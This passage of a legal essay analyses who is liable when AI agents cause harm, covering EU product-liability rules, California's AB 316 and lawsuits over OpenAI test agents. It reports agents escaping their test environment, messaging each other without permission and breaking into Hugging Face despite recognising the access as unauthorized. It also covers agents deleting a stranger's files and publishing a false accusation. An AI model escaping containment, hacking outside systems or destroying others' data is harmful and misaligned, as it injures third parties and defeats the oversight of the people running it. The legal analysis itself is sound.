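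Strict product liability also applies only to those in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products. A free sample counts if it promotes a business, but a neighbour's home-made jam does not. OpenClaw is free, and a non-profit distributes it. Its corporate sponsors presumably expect some commercial benefit, but sponsoring a program isn't the same as selling it. The volunteers who write the code are even less like sellers.

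Victims can still sue an open-source developer for negligence, and the disclaimer in the licence doesn't bind someone who never accepted it. They would have to show that a person who publishes free code owes a duty of care to strangers, and there is little case law on that question. A 1997 federal law protects many non-profit volunteers from liability for ordinary carelessness, but it doesn't protect the organisation.

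The tradesman's most serious problem is that his loss, $40,000 of cancelled work, is purely financial. Product liability covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself, but generally not financial loss alone. Courts apply a similar limit to many negligence claims. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses lost customers when a long gas leak emptied the surrounding neighbourhood, and California's Supreme Court refused to let them recover income lost without injury or property damage. The tradesman's loss is of the same kind, so he would have to rely on defamation law.

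The stranger can at least argue that the archive was property. If a court in that state treats digital files as property, the stranger can in principle recover the $3,000 repair bill. Otherwise, the bill is another financial loss and the product claim fails.

### The new European rules and when they apply

European Union legislation has settled several points that American courts still argue about. Directive 2024/2853, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), replaces a 1985 directive and, like that directive, imposes strict liability.

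The new rules apply to products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which a European Parliament summary still uses, but according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a correction made the start date a day earlier. Products placed on the market before then stay under the 1985 rules. Lawyers disputed whether those rules covered software, and the rules did not mention deleted data.

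It isn't always clear when software reaches the market. For physical goods, EU guidance treats each item separately, so a toaster of an old design comes under the new rules if the maker first supplies it in 2027. It is unsettled how this applies to a download or an online model. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new directive. OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026, so a claim over an unchanged copy could depend on when that copy is considered to have reached the market.

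A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by 9 December. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had drafts, seven that had taken first steps, and five that had made no known public progress (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain). Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that it passed the law that month. At least four states were therefore ready, and the Netherlands and Slovakia were also aiming for the autumn. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

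In a country that misses the deadline, the stranger can't sue a company under the directive itself, because a directive binds governments, not private parties. Judges must interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. If that isn't enough, the stranger may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay, though few people would do this for $3,000.

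### Who manufactured an OpenClaw agent

Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the user's computer or on the supplier's servers. The manufacturer is whoever develops it, has it developed, or puts their own name on it, including the provider of an AI system. Information isn't a product, and neither is "the mere source code of software". The OpenClaw Foundation might argue that it only publishes source code, but this argument is weak because people install and run the program.

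The exemption for free and open-source software is a much better defence. It applies when somebody develops or supplies the software outside a commercial activity. A non-profit normally qualifies, but it can lose the exemption if it charges for the software, or if it takes personal data and uses it for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Supplying software free of charge can also be commercial, for example as part of a sponsorship campaign.

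A victim would argue that OpenClaw is commercial because it has business backers and its founder works for a company that earns money when agents use its models. The foundation could cite the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products. Under its preamble, financial support from manufacturers doesn't by itself make an open-source project commercial. The Act is separate from product liability law, but a court would probably want the two to agree. The foundation is therefore likely to be exempt for the free program, unless it starts selling something with it.

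The paid model is a separate product. OpenClaw can't function without a model, so the online model looks like a "related service" under the directive, meaning a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. A manufacturer is liable for a related service only if the service is within its control, meaning the manufacturer supplied it or agreed to its connection. Making a connection possible or recommending certain brands is not enough. OpenClaw lets its owner choose among providers, so even a foundation without the exemption could argue that it didn't make or adopt the model.

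The model provider can't use the same argument to avoid liability. It supplies software commercially, so it is the manufacturer of the model, and a victim can sue it if the model itself is defective. In the basic version of Harm B, where a free harness calls a paid model, the provider is probably the only one of the two makers that the directive covers.

This is awkward for the stranger because the most obvious flaw is that nobody had to approve the deletion, and the foundation chose that default. The provider could argue that its model is safe in a harness that asks for approval. The stranger's best answer is that a court must consider the foreseeable effect of other products used with the model. A large provider knows that popular harnesses run commands without approval, so people may be entitled to expect a model that behaves acceptably in them.

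The answer changes with the way people obtain the agent:

- **A company sells a hosted OpenClaw with a model included.** It manufactured the whole product and answers for defects in the free code too. If the model caused the defect, the victim can also sue the model provider.
- **A company changes OpenClaw and sells the result.** A substantial modification makes it the manufacturer of the modified product. The change must affect the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way its maker didn't foresee, and must also alter or increase the danger. The company escapes if it proves that the harm came from a part it hadn't affected.
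- **The owner edits the personality file at home.** They aren't acting commercially and don't become a manufacturer, however drastic the edits. They can still be liable for negligence.
- **The owner runs free weights on their own computer.** The company that released them might claim the open-source exemption. It would have difficulty if it gave the model away to promote a paid service, or if its licence restricts what people may do with the weights.

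If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. This could spare a German victim having to enforce a judgment in California.

### Defects, updates and learning

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the maker presented it, how people will foreseeably use or misuse it, its cybersecurity, and its ability to learn or acquire new features. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for behaviour that causes harm. A model provider can therefore hardly use the autonomy defence, since an agent's unpredictability is a reason to hold its maker responsible.

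Warnings also protect a manufacturer less than they do in American law. They form part of the product's presentation, but they can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Advising users to assume that someone can manipulate the model would be a poor defence for a company that sold OpenClaw to beginners.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This defence fails if the defect came from an update, a related service, a substantial modification or the lack of an update needed for safety, and that cause was within the manufacturer's control. If a provider replaces the model on its servers and the new version deletes files more readily, the provider can't rely on the product having been safe when the owner signed up. But if the owner ignored a security update, the developer may have a defence, because installing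 it was outside the developer's control.

The directive treats a substantial change caused by an AI system's continuous learning like any other substantial modification. An OpenClaw agent usually changes the text files its model reads rather than the model itself, sometimes because its owner told it to and sometimes because it wrote down something from a forum. A court would have to decide whether a new memory file counts as a modification at all. A commercial harness maker that designed the agent to keep such files would have difficulty denying responsibility for the result, because it authorised that kind of change.

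A manufacturer also isn't liable if the best scientific and technical knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a survey updated in August 2026, reports that Germany, the Netherlands and seven other countries chose to keep this defence, while Finland's draft leaves it out. The defence is unlikely to help manufacturers much with familiar failures such as prompt injection and unwanted deletion. It could matter if an agent behaved in a way no researcher had seen before, and the victim's rights would then depend on the country.

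Only fault by the victim, or by somebody for whom the victim is responsible, can reduce what the manufacturer owes. If a planted post had tricked a defective agent into deleting the archive, the manufacturer could not subtract a share for the attacker. Nor could it subtract one for the owner's vague request, because the owner isn't the victim.

### Why Harm A falls outside and Harm B may fall within

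The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for professional purposes. Under its preamble, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell agents under their own brand will similarly be liable without fault for injuries to people but not for lost money.

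Harm A therefore falls outside the directive. The tradesman lost reputation and $40,000 of work, and neither is on the list, so the directive wouldn't help him even if every company in the chain admitted that its software had failed. A second problem is that his complaint is about false information. In the *Krone* case of 2021, an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate tip didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

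His position would be different if the accusation had made him ill. Depression diagnosed by a doctor could count as psychological harm, and he could then claim the income he lost because of the illness. He still couldn't claim for the jobs that customers had cancelled before he fell ill, and he would have to show that *Krone* doesn't bar his claim.

Harm B fits much better because the scans were private, the agent destroyed them, and the directive expressly covers the cost of restoring data. The old rules' €500 minimum for property damage no longer applies. If the storage service had kept a free backup, the stranger would have had no financial loss to claim. Whether the stranger can claim for sentimental value depends on national law, and German law generally allows payment for distress only in cases of injury to the person, such as harm to the body or health.

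The directive would not cover the scans if the stranger sold family-history research and used them in it, because it excludes data used even partly for work. It is less strict about physical property, so a laptop used both at home and for work still qualifies. PocketOS, the company whose production data an agent deleted, could not claim because it used the data for business and because only human beings can claim.

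### Evidence and presumptions

The stranger still has to prove a defect in a program running on someone else's computer and servers. If the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form. The defendant may also have to compile what it has into a new document.

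The stranger could ask a model provider for the text the harness sent that night, the command the model returned, and tests of how often that version deleted files without confirmation. Victims in the 2026 incidents could have used such records to answer many of the questions that blocked them. But the duty to disclose covers only the parties to the claim. The agent's owner holds the interaction log and isn't a manufacturer, so if the stranger sues only the provider, national rules decide whether the court can make the owner produce it. National laws also differ on enforcement. Freeman and colleagues report that Finland would not back disclosure orders with fines.

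The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to hand over the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, such as a legal requirement to keep logs.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle, which is similar to Lior's driverless car. The provider would argue that an agent is not malfunctioning when it deletes files because somebody asked for space. The stranger would reply that nobody wants a clean-up to destroy another person's family photographs, and a court could accept either argument.

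If a defect is established and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. Another presumption is likely to be more useful in AI cases. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the stranger to prove the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the stranger shows they are likely. The stranger doesn't have to explain how the model works. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", which could make this presumption easier to obtain there. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

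One successful claim could also help other victims, because a court may treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. Customers of an online model often use exactly the same version, so this argument may be even stronger for them than for buyers of pacemakers from the same batch. A provider would reply that the harness and the instructions differed in each case. The release of a safer version, such as OpenClaw 2.0 with its security changes, doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

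### Marketplaces and exclusion clauses

An online marketplace where consumers can buy from traders at a distance can be liable for a defective product that it didn't make, but only if it presents the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, supplied it. Even then, it is liable only if the victim asks it to identify a responsible business in the EU, or whoever supplied the product to it, and it fails to do so within a month.

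A shop that sold skills under its own brand could meet these conditions. The forum in Harm A doesn't, because it publishes posts and sells nothing to the tradesman or his customers. The storage service in Harm B isn't a marketplace either, but it is the manufacturer of its own software. If that software had ignored a read-only setting, the stranger could sue the service for that defect.

When several businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the full amount from any one of them (joint and several liability). If a hosted OpenClaw and the model inside it were both defective, the stranger could recover the full $3,000 from whichever company was easier to sue, and the two companies could then dispute how much each owed. A larger manufacturer that uses a small software company's component may agree to give up its right to reimbursement from that company, but the agreement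 doesn't affect the victim.

Under the directive, no contract or national law may exclude or limit a manufacturer's liability to the victim. The $100 caps and "as is" clauses in providers' terms therefore don't block or reduce a victim's claim, even if the victim accepted them. The victim has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the responsible business. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market.

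### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive left to national law

The European Commission had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for losses like the tradesman's. It proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove for any damage that national law already covered, without creating strict liability or a new kind of compensation.

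It would mainly have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link between a defendant's carelessness and what the AI did. The presumption would have applied only if the victim proved the carelessness and the link was reasonably likely. For systems that weren't high-risk, the court would also have had to find the link excessively difficult to prove.

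The proposed presumption would have helped the tradesman more against the model provider than against the agent's owner. For people using AI privately, it would have applied mostly where they had materially interfered with how the system operated, and an owner who was asleep and had kept the default settings had hardly interfered. To recover from the provider, the tradesman would still have needed a national law that compensates financial loss caused by carelessness.

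With the proposal gone, national law determines what counts as careless, who must prove causation, and whether a victim can recover lost income. The outcome of Harm A could therefore differ between countries such as France and Germany, whose negligence laws treat financial loss differently. National law also governs all claims against private owners, because the product directive covers only businesses in the supply chain.

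The European Parliament debated the gap in October 2026. Socialist and Green members wanted liability rules back, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but it doesn't give victims a right to compensation. Jahangir (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026) notes that recent incidents have also raised the question of harm during testing, before a system is on sale. The product directive may not cover such harm, because it generally applies only once a company has placed the product on the market or put it into service.

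The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. The comparison fits agents that injure people or destroy private files, which the new product directive already covers. Harm A is closer to a charger that causes its owner to lose a customer without damaging anything, and the directive wouldn't make that charger's manufacturer pay either.

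## The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A legal non-profit and the state of California have since sued OpenAI. The plaintiffs rely on laws about hacking, unfair business practices and public safety, and neither argues that the agents were a defective product. Both want a court to hold the company responsible for acts that, by its own account, no human directed.

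### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Most of the agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on their tasks got onto the internet and then into other companies' systems. Most of the agents behind the intrusion ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

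The research non-profit METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with each other without permission. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they sent about 70,000 messages and that 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for several of Hugging Face's systems.

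These figures are good evidence of the attack's scale, but they are not all independent. OpenAI supplied METR with the agents' transcripts and asked it to examine only 7 to 13 July. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the non-profit that sued OpenAI also puts the number of attacking agents at roughly 700. However, the non-profit drew on the reports by METR and OpenAI.

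The dates matter more than the numbers in court, because they bear on what OpenAI's staff knew:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent exchanging unauthorised messages, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **5 July:** Security staff opened an incident after the agents' activity had caused an outage. They made repairs and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders of this response did not understand how significant the messages were.
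- **10 to 13 July:** The agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 and 17 July:** Hugging Face announced the attack. OpenAI, which was a customer, asked whether its own data was affected.
- **19 to 21 July:** A security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents. They made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced it the next day.

Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, writes that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI has published a different account, in which its own monitoring raised the alert and it then notified Hugging Face. The difference could matter at trial because California accuses OpenAI of inadequate monitoring, although the alert came about a week too late in both accounts.

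### The non-profit's claims

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. It mainly alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime statute, Penal Code section 502. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused someone to access them, took or used data from them, and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for harmful code.

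LASST could not sue directly under section 502 because it owns neither the computers nor the data. It sued instead under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice. LASST also calls OpenAI's practices unfair, arguing that OpenAI makes outsiders bear the harm from its unsafe decisions (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It objects in particular to OpenAI's turning off safeguards and giving agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

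A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public. This argument has support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the California Supreme Court accepted that staff time can be enough if an organisation spends it protecting an existing mission rather than preparing a lawsuit. OpenAI could still ask how much of LASST's time went to each purpose, and whether three briefings were a loss or the group's normal work.

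LASST is asking for an injunction forbidding OpenAI to knowingly access computers without authorization, directly or through agents. It isn't asking for damages, which this law does not offer private claimants. But if agents escaped again and nobody at OpenAI noticed, the company could argue that it had not knowingly accessed anything and so had not violated the order.

Hugging Face would be a more natural claimant because it owned the computers. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said his group acted because Hugging Face had not, which he attributed to unspecified "structural reasons". OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the break-in a serious incident but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

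### The state's claims

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that this appears to be the first suit by a US state over the incident. Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, before the intrusion. On 28 September, the state asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

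Bonta's first claim is public nuisance, which means a condition that endangers or obstructs a whole community, such as a polluted river. He argues that OpenAI endangers the public by testing powerful models without securing or monitoring them properly. California courts have applied this law to dangerous products before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court largely upheld an order requiring paint companies to pay to deal with lead paint in old homes, because the companies had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was hazardous.

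That case suggests the state needs to prove that OpenAI knew of the danger, but not that anyone knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. OpenAI could reply that a break-in at one company is a private injury and that it has since fixed its testing environment. The state can partly answer this, because OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. Stanciuc also lists earlier incidents involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites.

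The state's second claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, alleges that OpenAI misled the public, which LASST's reported claims do not emphasise. In the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta contrasts OpenAI's assurances about strict controls and constant oversight with signs of escape that the company "ignored or missed". This claim concerns what people at OpenAI told the public, so the agents' autonomy is much less relevant. The state would have to identify the statements and show that they were likely to deceive people.

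Bonta also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. His office also calls these "cyber incidents", but OpenAI could lose control of an agent without it attacking an outsider, and some agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. Any incidents that OpenAI discovered only after July aren't evidence of what it knew before then. A smaller number of well-documented warnings from May and June would be better evidence that the attack was foreseeable.

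The state wants an injunction, an order making OpenAI give up profits from practices the state calls risky, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if a judge counted misleading statements by how many people they reached. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, based on a count of communications. Civil penalties go to public funds and would not compensate Hugging Face.

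OpenAI's reply to California was more conciliatory than its reply to LASST. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a statement in which Pusateri objected that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the company's published reports and strengthened safeguards, and promised to keep working with Bonta's office. The objection may be fair politically, but it is a weak legal defence and could even support the state's argument that the risk was well known.

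Coverage of the two suits does not mention any ruling so far.

### What California's ban on the autonomy defence does

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which lawyers often call AB 316 after the bill that created it. The section took effect on 1 January 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*).

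The definition of AI is broad. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee sets it out, it covers machine-based systems that work out from their input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A forum post and a deleted archive both fit. Applied to Harms A and B, the rule would work as follows:

- **The owner** used the AI, and the rule has no exception for hobbyists.
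- **The model provider** developed it.
- **The harness developer** is probably covered, because the harness is what lets the model's output affect anything. The OpenClaw Foundation might argue that its program only passes text along and infers nothing.
- **The platform host** is not covered just because it published a post or carried out a deletion. It would be covered if its own AI allegedly caused the harm.

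The ban applies only to this defence. A defendant can still raise other defences, present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that another person or entity was partly at fault. The California Legislature clarified these limits in amendments of 2 September 2025, shortly before the bill became law.

In Harm B, the owner can therefore still argue that the deletion was unforeseeable, but not that the agent acted on its own. Much of the evidence for the two arguments would be the same, but if the deletion was foreseeable, the court may not accept the agent's independence as an excuse for the owner.

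In Harm A, the owner could blame the person who planted the accusation, the model provider or the harness developer. An agent is presumably not a "person or entity", so a defendant should not be able to assign part of the fault to the agent and leave that share of the damages unpaid.

In Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the bill's author called it a "simple but powerful guardrail". The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted", which seems more accurate. California already held people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, and the new section doesn't create a claim or make anyone strictly liable. It mostly saves victims from having to argue about whether software can be at fault.

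Even that benefit is uncertain in LASST's case. The ban concerns harm to the plaintiff, but the agents harmed Hugging Face. OpenAI might argue that LASST lost hours because it chose to hold briefings.

### Hacking without a human who intended it

LASST has a more serious problem with section 502, which requires it to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. AB 316 stops OpenAI from defending itself by blaming the AI, but OpenAI could still deny that LASST has proved its case by saying that none of its staff knew about the intrusion.

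Under California criminal statutes, a person generally acts "knowingly" if they know the relevant facts, even if they don't know that those facts make the act illegal. The federal hacking law requires intentional access. OpenAI's staff did not discover the agents' connection to Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the main break-in. If that account is accurate, every human involved may have lacked the knowledge or intent that these laws require.

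The agents themselves may have known. Lotz reports that LASST alleges they acted "knowingly", and their written reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, supports this. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". METR found that some agents recognised their conduct as unethical and outside the scope of the task.

American agency law doesn't attribute a program's knowledge to its user the way it attributes an employee's knowledge to an employer. A model's reasoning text is also an imperfect guide to why it acted. A court might still use the text as evidence of how the system behaved and of what OpenAI's staff would have seen if they had read it in time.

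LASST also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness". In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court described willful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirming it. The strongest evidence would be that OpenAI resumed its tests after the incident of 5 July. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew by then that the agents were out of control.

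OpenAI would reply that its staff had repaired the faults they understood. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that it could have responded faster to some early signals. That admission is useful for a negligence claim, but missing a warning is different from deliberately avoiding the truth. To prove deliberate avoidance, LASST would need further evidence, such as a message in which a manager decided not to investigate.

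It could also try to combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add up the knowledge of a bank's employees, so the bank could not avoid liability on the ground that each employee knew only a part. This fits OpenAI's account, in which one team saw the messages in May and different leaders handled the incident in July. Many courts have been reluctant to extend the idea to crimes that require intent. Even the combined knowledge might show only that agents were reaching the internet, not that they were breaking into Hugging Face.

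Requiring knowledge or intent for a crime protects people from being convicted because their agent did something they didn't expect. But when a hacking law is the basis for a civil claim, the same requirement can favour a company that monitors its agents less, because it knows less about what they do. OpenAI is now investing in closer monitoring, which should prevent some attacks and would also make it harder for the company to claim ignorance if another one happened.

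Private owners benefit even more from the requirement. It would be hard to prove, for example, that Andrew Bird knowingly caused his agent to remove a stranger from the gym's waitlist. An owner who finds out that an agent is breaking into accounts and leaves it running has a much weaker defense. A bill in Congress would amend the federal hacking law.

Victims can often avoid having to prove intent by choosing a different claim. Negligence does not require intent, so Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI took too little care in containing its agents. OpenAI would probably dispute how much of the loss the law compensates, but it could not defeat the claim just by showing that nobody wanted the attack. The state's nuisance claim also requires less proof than a hacking claim.

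Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has taken the position that AI agents are not independent actors. The FTC is the federal regulator that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and a practice can generally be unfair or deceptive without intent to harm. His position therefore matters most where the hacking laws are weakest. It fits the rule that software is an instrument, but it does not bind courts or settle whether the actor behind a particular agent is its owner, the model provider or somebody else.

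### One company in three roles

OpenAI trained the models, built the system that ran them and set their tasks, so it was the model provider, harness developer and operator. Hugging Face was both the platform host and the victim. If a judge decides that someone is liable for what the agents did, OpenAI is the obvious defendant.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in Amazon's case against Perplexity suggests that the customer accessed the computers. OpenAI's test had no customer, so the same reasoning suggests that OpenAI accessed them here. There is also little room to argue over whose permission makes access lawful, because neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face's users could authorise a break-in to Hugging Face's servers.

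OpenAI could still try to shift part of the blame. The agents used credentials that other people had left exposed online and flaws in other companies' software, and AB 316 allows such evidence. In a claim for damages, a court might have to decide how much responsibility belongs to someone who carelessly exposed a password. Neither pending suit seeks damages for Hugging Face's losses, so the courts are unlikely to divide responsibility in detail in either case.

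A ruling that an agent's written reasoning counts as its operator's knowledge would greatly help the tradesman in Harm A, who could then search the log for signs that the agent doubted the accusation before publishing it. A ruling that OpenAI tested its models carelessly would help him much less. His case involves an owner who kept the default settings, a foundation that gave away the harness and a provider whose ordinary safeguards were presumably switched on, and each could blame a decision made by one of the others.

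Both complaints are also only allegations, and the parties may settle before anyone proves them, as they did in the *Garcia* case over Character.AI. But litigation could make more documents public. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, and Stanciuc reports that the state complained of receiving mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. If OpenAI told them to stay inside the test environment, it could cite the prompt as a precaution. If it told them only to solve the task, the state would have better evidence that the company left the agents to set their own limits.

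## Legal theories of how to divide the loss

In the lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack, one company trained the models, ran them and set their tasks. In Harm A and Harm B, different people did those things, and judges have very little precedent for dividing a loss among them. Legal scholars have proposed several rules. They disagree mainly about whether a victim should have to prove carelessness, and how far the person who starts an agent should be liable for what it does without being asked.

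### Setting aside the agent's state of mind

Many laws make liability depend on what the wrongdoer knew or wanted. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that companies could escape these laws by using software that has no intentions in the human sense. They suggest that courts could presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Alternatively, where a law depends on what a human knew or meant, courts could ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. They argue that, in general, nobody should get a lighter duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

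For defamation, they compare a language model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because the model predicts text and doesn't research a story. Its designers would have to choose training material carefully, filter and test the output, and keep updating the system. A person who publishes the output would have to take reasonable steps to check it. Someone who hosts an AI program would have to make it reasonably safe, and this duty would cover a company selling a hosted version of OpenClaw.

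In Harm A, the tradesman could therefore base claims on the owner's failure to check and on the software's design. He would gain little against the owner, since a private person suing for defamation usually has to prove only negligence already. A politician in his place would gain much more, because he would have to prove a lack of reasonable care instead of actual malice.

But actual malice is a constitutional rule that protects human speakers, and the agent still has a human owner. An owner who fears paying for one false warning may stop the agent from repeating true ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. They add that readers' interest in hearing a statement doesn't excuse a human who publishes it with actual malice. Their reply answers the objection for the program but not for its owner. The Georgia judge in *Walters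 v. OpenAI* still applied the ordinary tests of negligence and actual malice.

Other scholars reject the premise that agents lack intentions. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an agent that can pursue ends in service of its goals has intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person. The dispute matters most for statutes that require knowledge or intent, such as hacking laws. It may matter less than it seems, because Ayres and Balkin would also let courts presume intent.

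### Strict liability for developers

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that AI developers should pay for harm even if they were careful, because they create risks that fall on other people, much as polluters do. Governments can tax carbon because they can estimate the harm from a ton of it, though they can rarely trace a particular flood to a particular factory. Weil thinks the risk from AI is hard to price in advance but the harm is easier to trace to a particular system, so developers should pay after the harm occurs.

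Strict liability would also spare courts from deciding how a careful AI company behaves, which is a difficult technical question. And it would give a company that already follows every established safety practice a reason to look for better ones. The law already treats blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger this way, an analogy that Weil draws in *Your AI Breaks It?*

Weil's main concern is a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for, so he wants juries to add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a disaster was possible. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages. Weil acknowledges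 that American law normally requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages and that courts dislike awards that are a high multiple of compensation. The multiple here is 200, and the US Supreme Court has suggested that few awards of ten times the compensation or more will be constitutional. Weil was still proposing strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance in February 2026, according to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026).

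Ramakrishnan objects that a general-purpose model brings many benefits its developer can't charge for, while strict liability would make the developer pay for all of the harm. For example, if a company must pay whenever somebody uses its model's answer about safe doses of a common medicine to hurt themselves, it will make the model say too little about doses. Weil replies that governments can subsidise beneficial AI directly. But as Ramakrishnan points out, a general subsidy wouldn't change the company's decision about doses. Only a subsidy for that particular kind of answer would, and no legislature is likely to design thousands of such subsidies.

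Ramakrishnan has the better argument about advice, but that argument is weaker for destructive actions. If the model provider had to pay for Harm B, it would probably train its model to ask before deleting other people's files, and few users would mind. Harm A is harder because a provider that had to pay for the tradesman's loss might stop its model from repeating any accusation against a named person, including a true warning about a real fraud.

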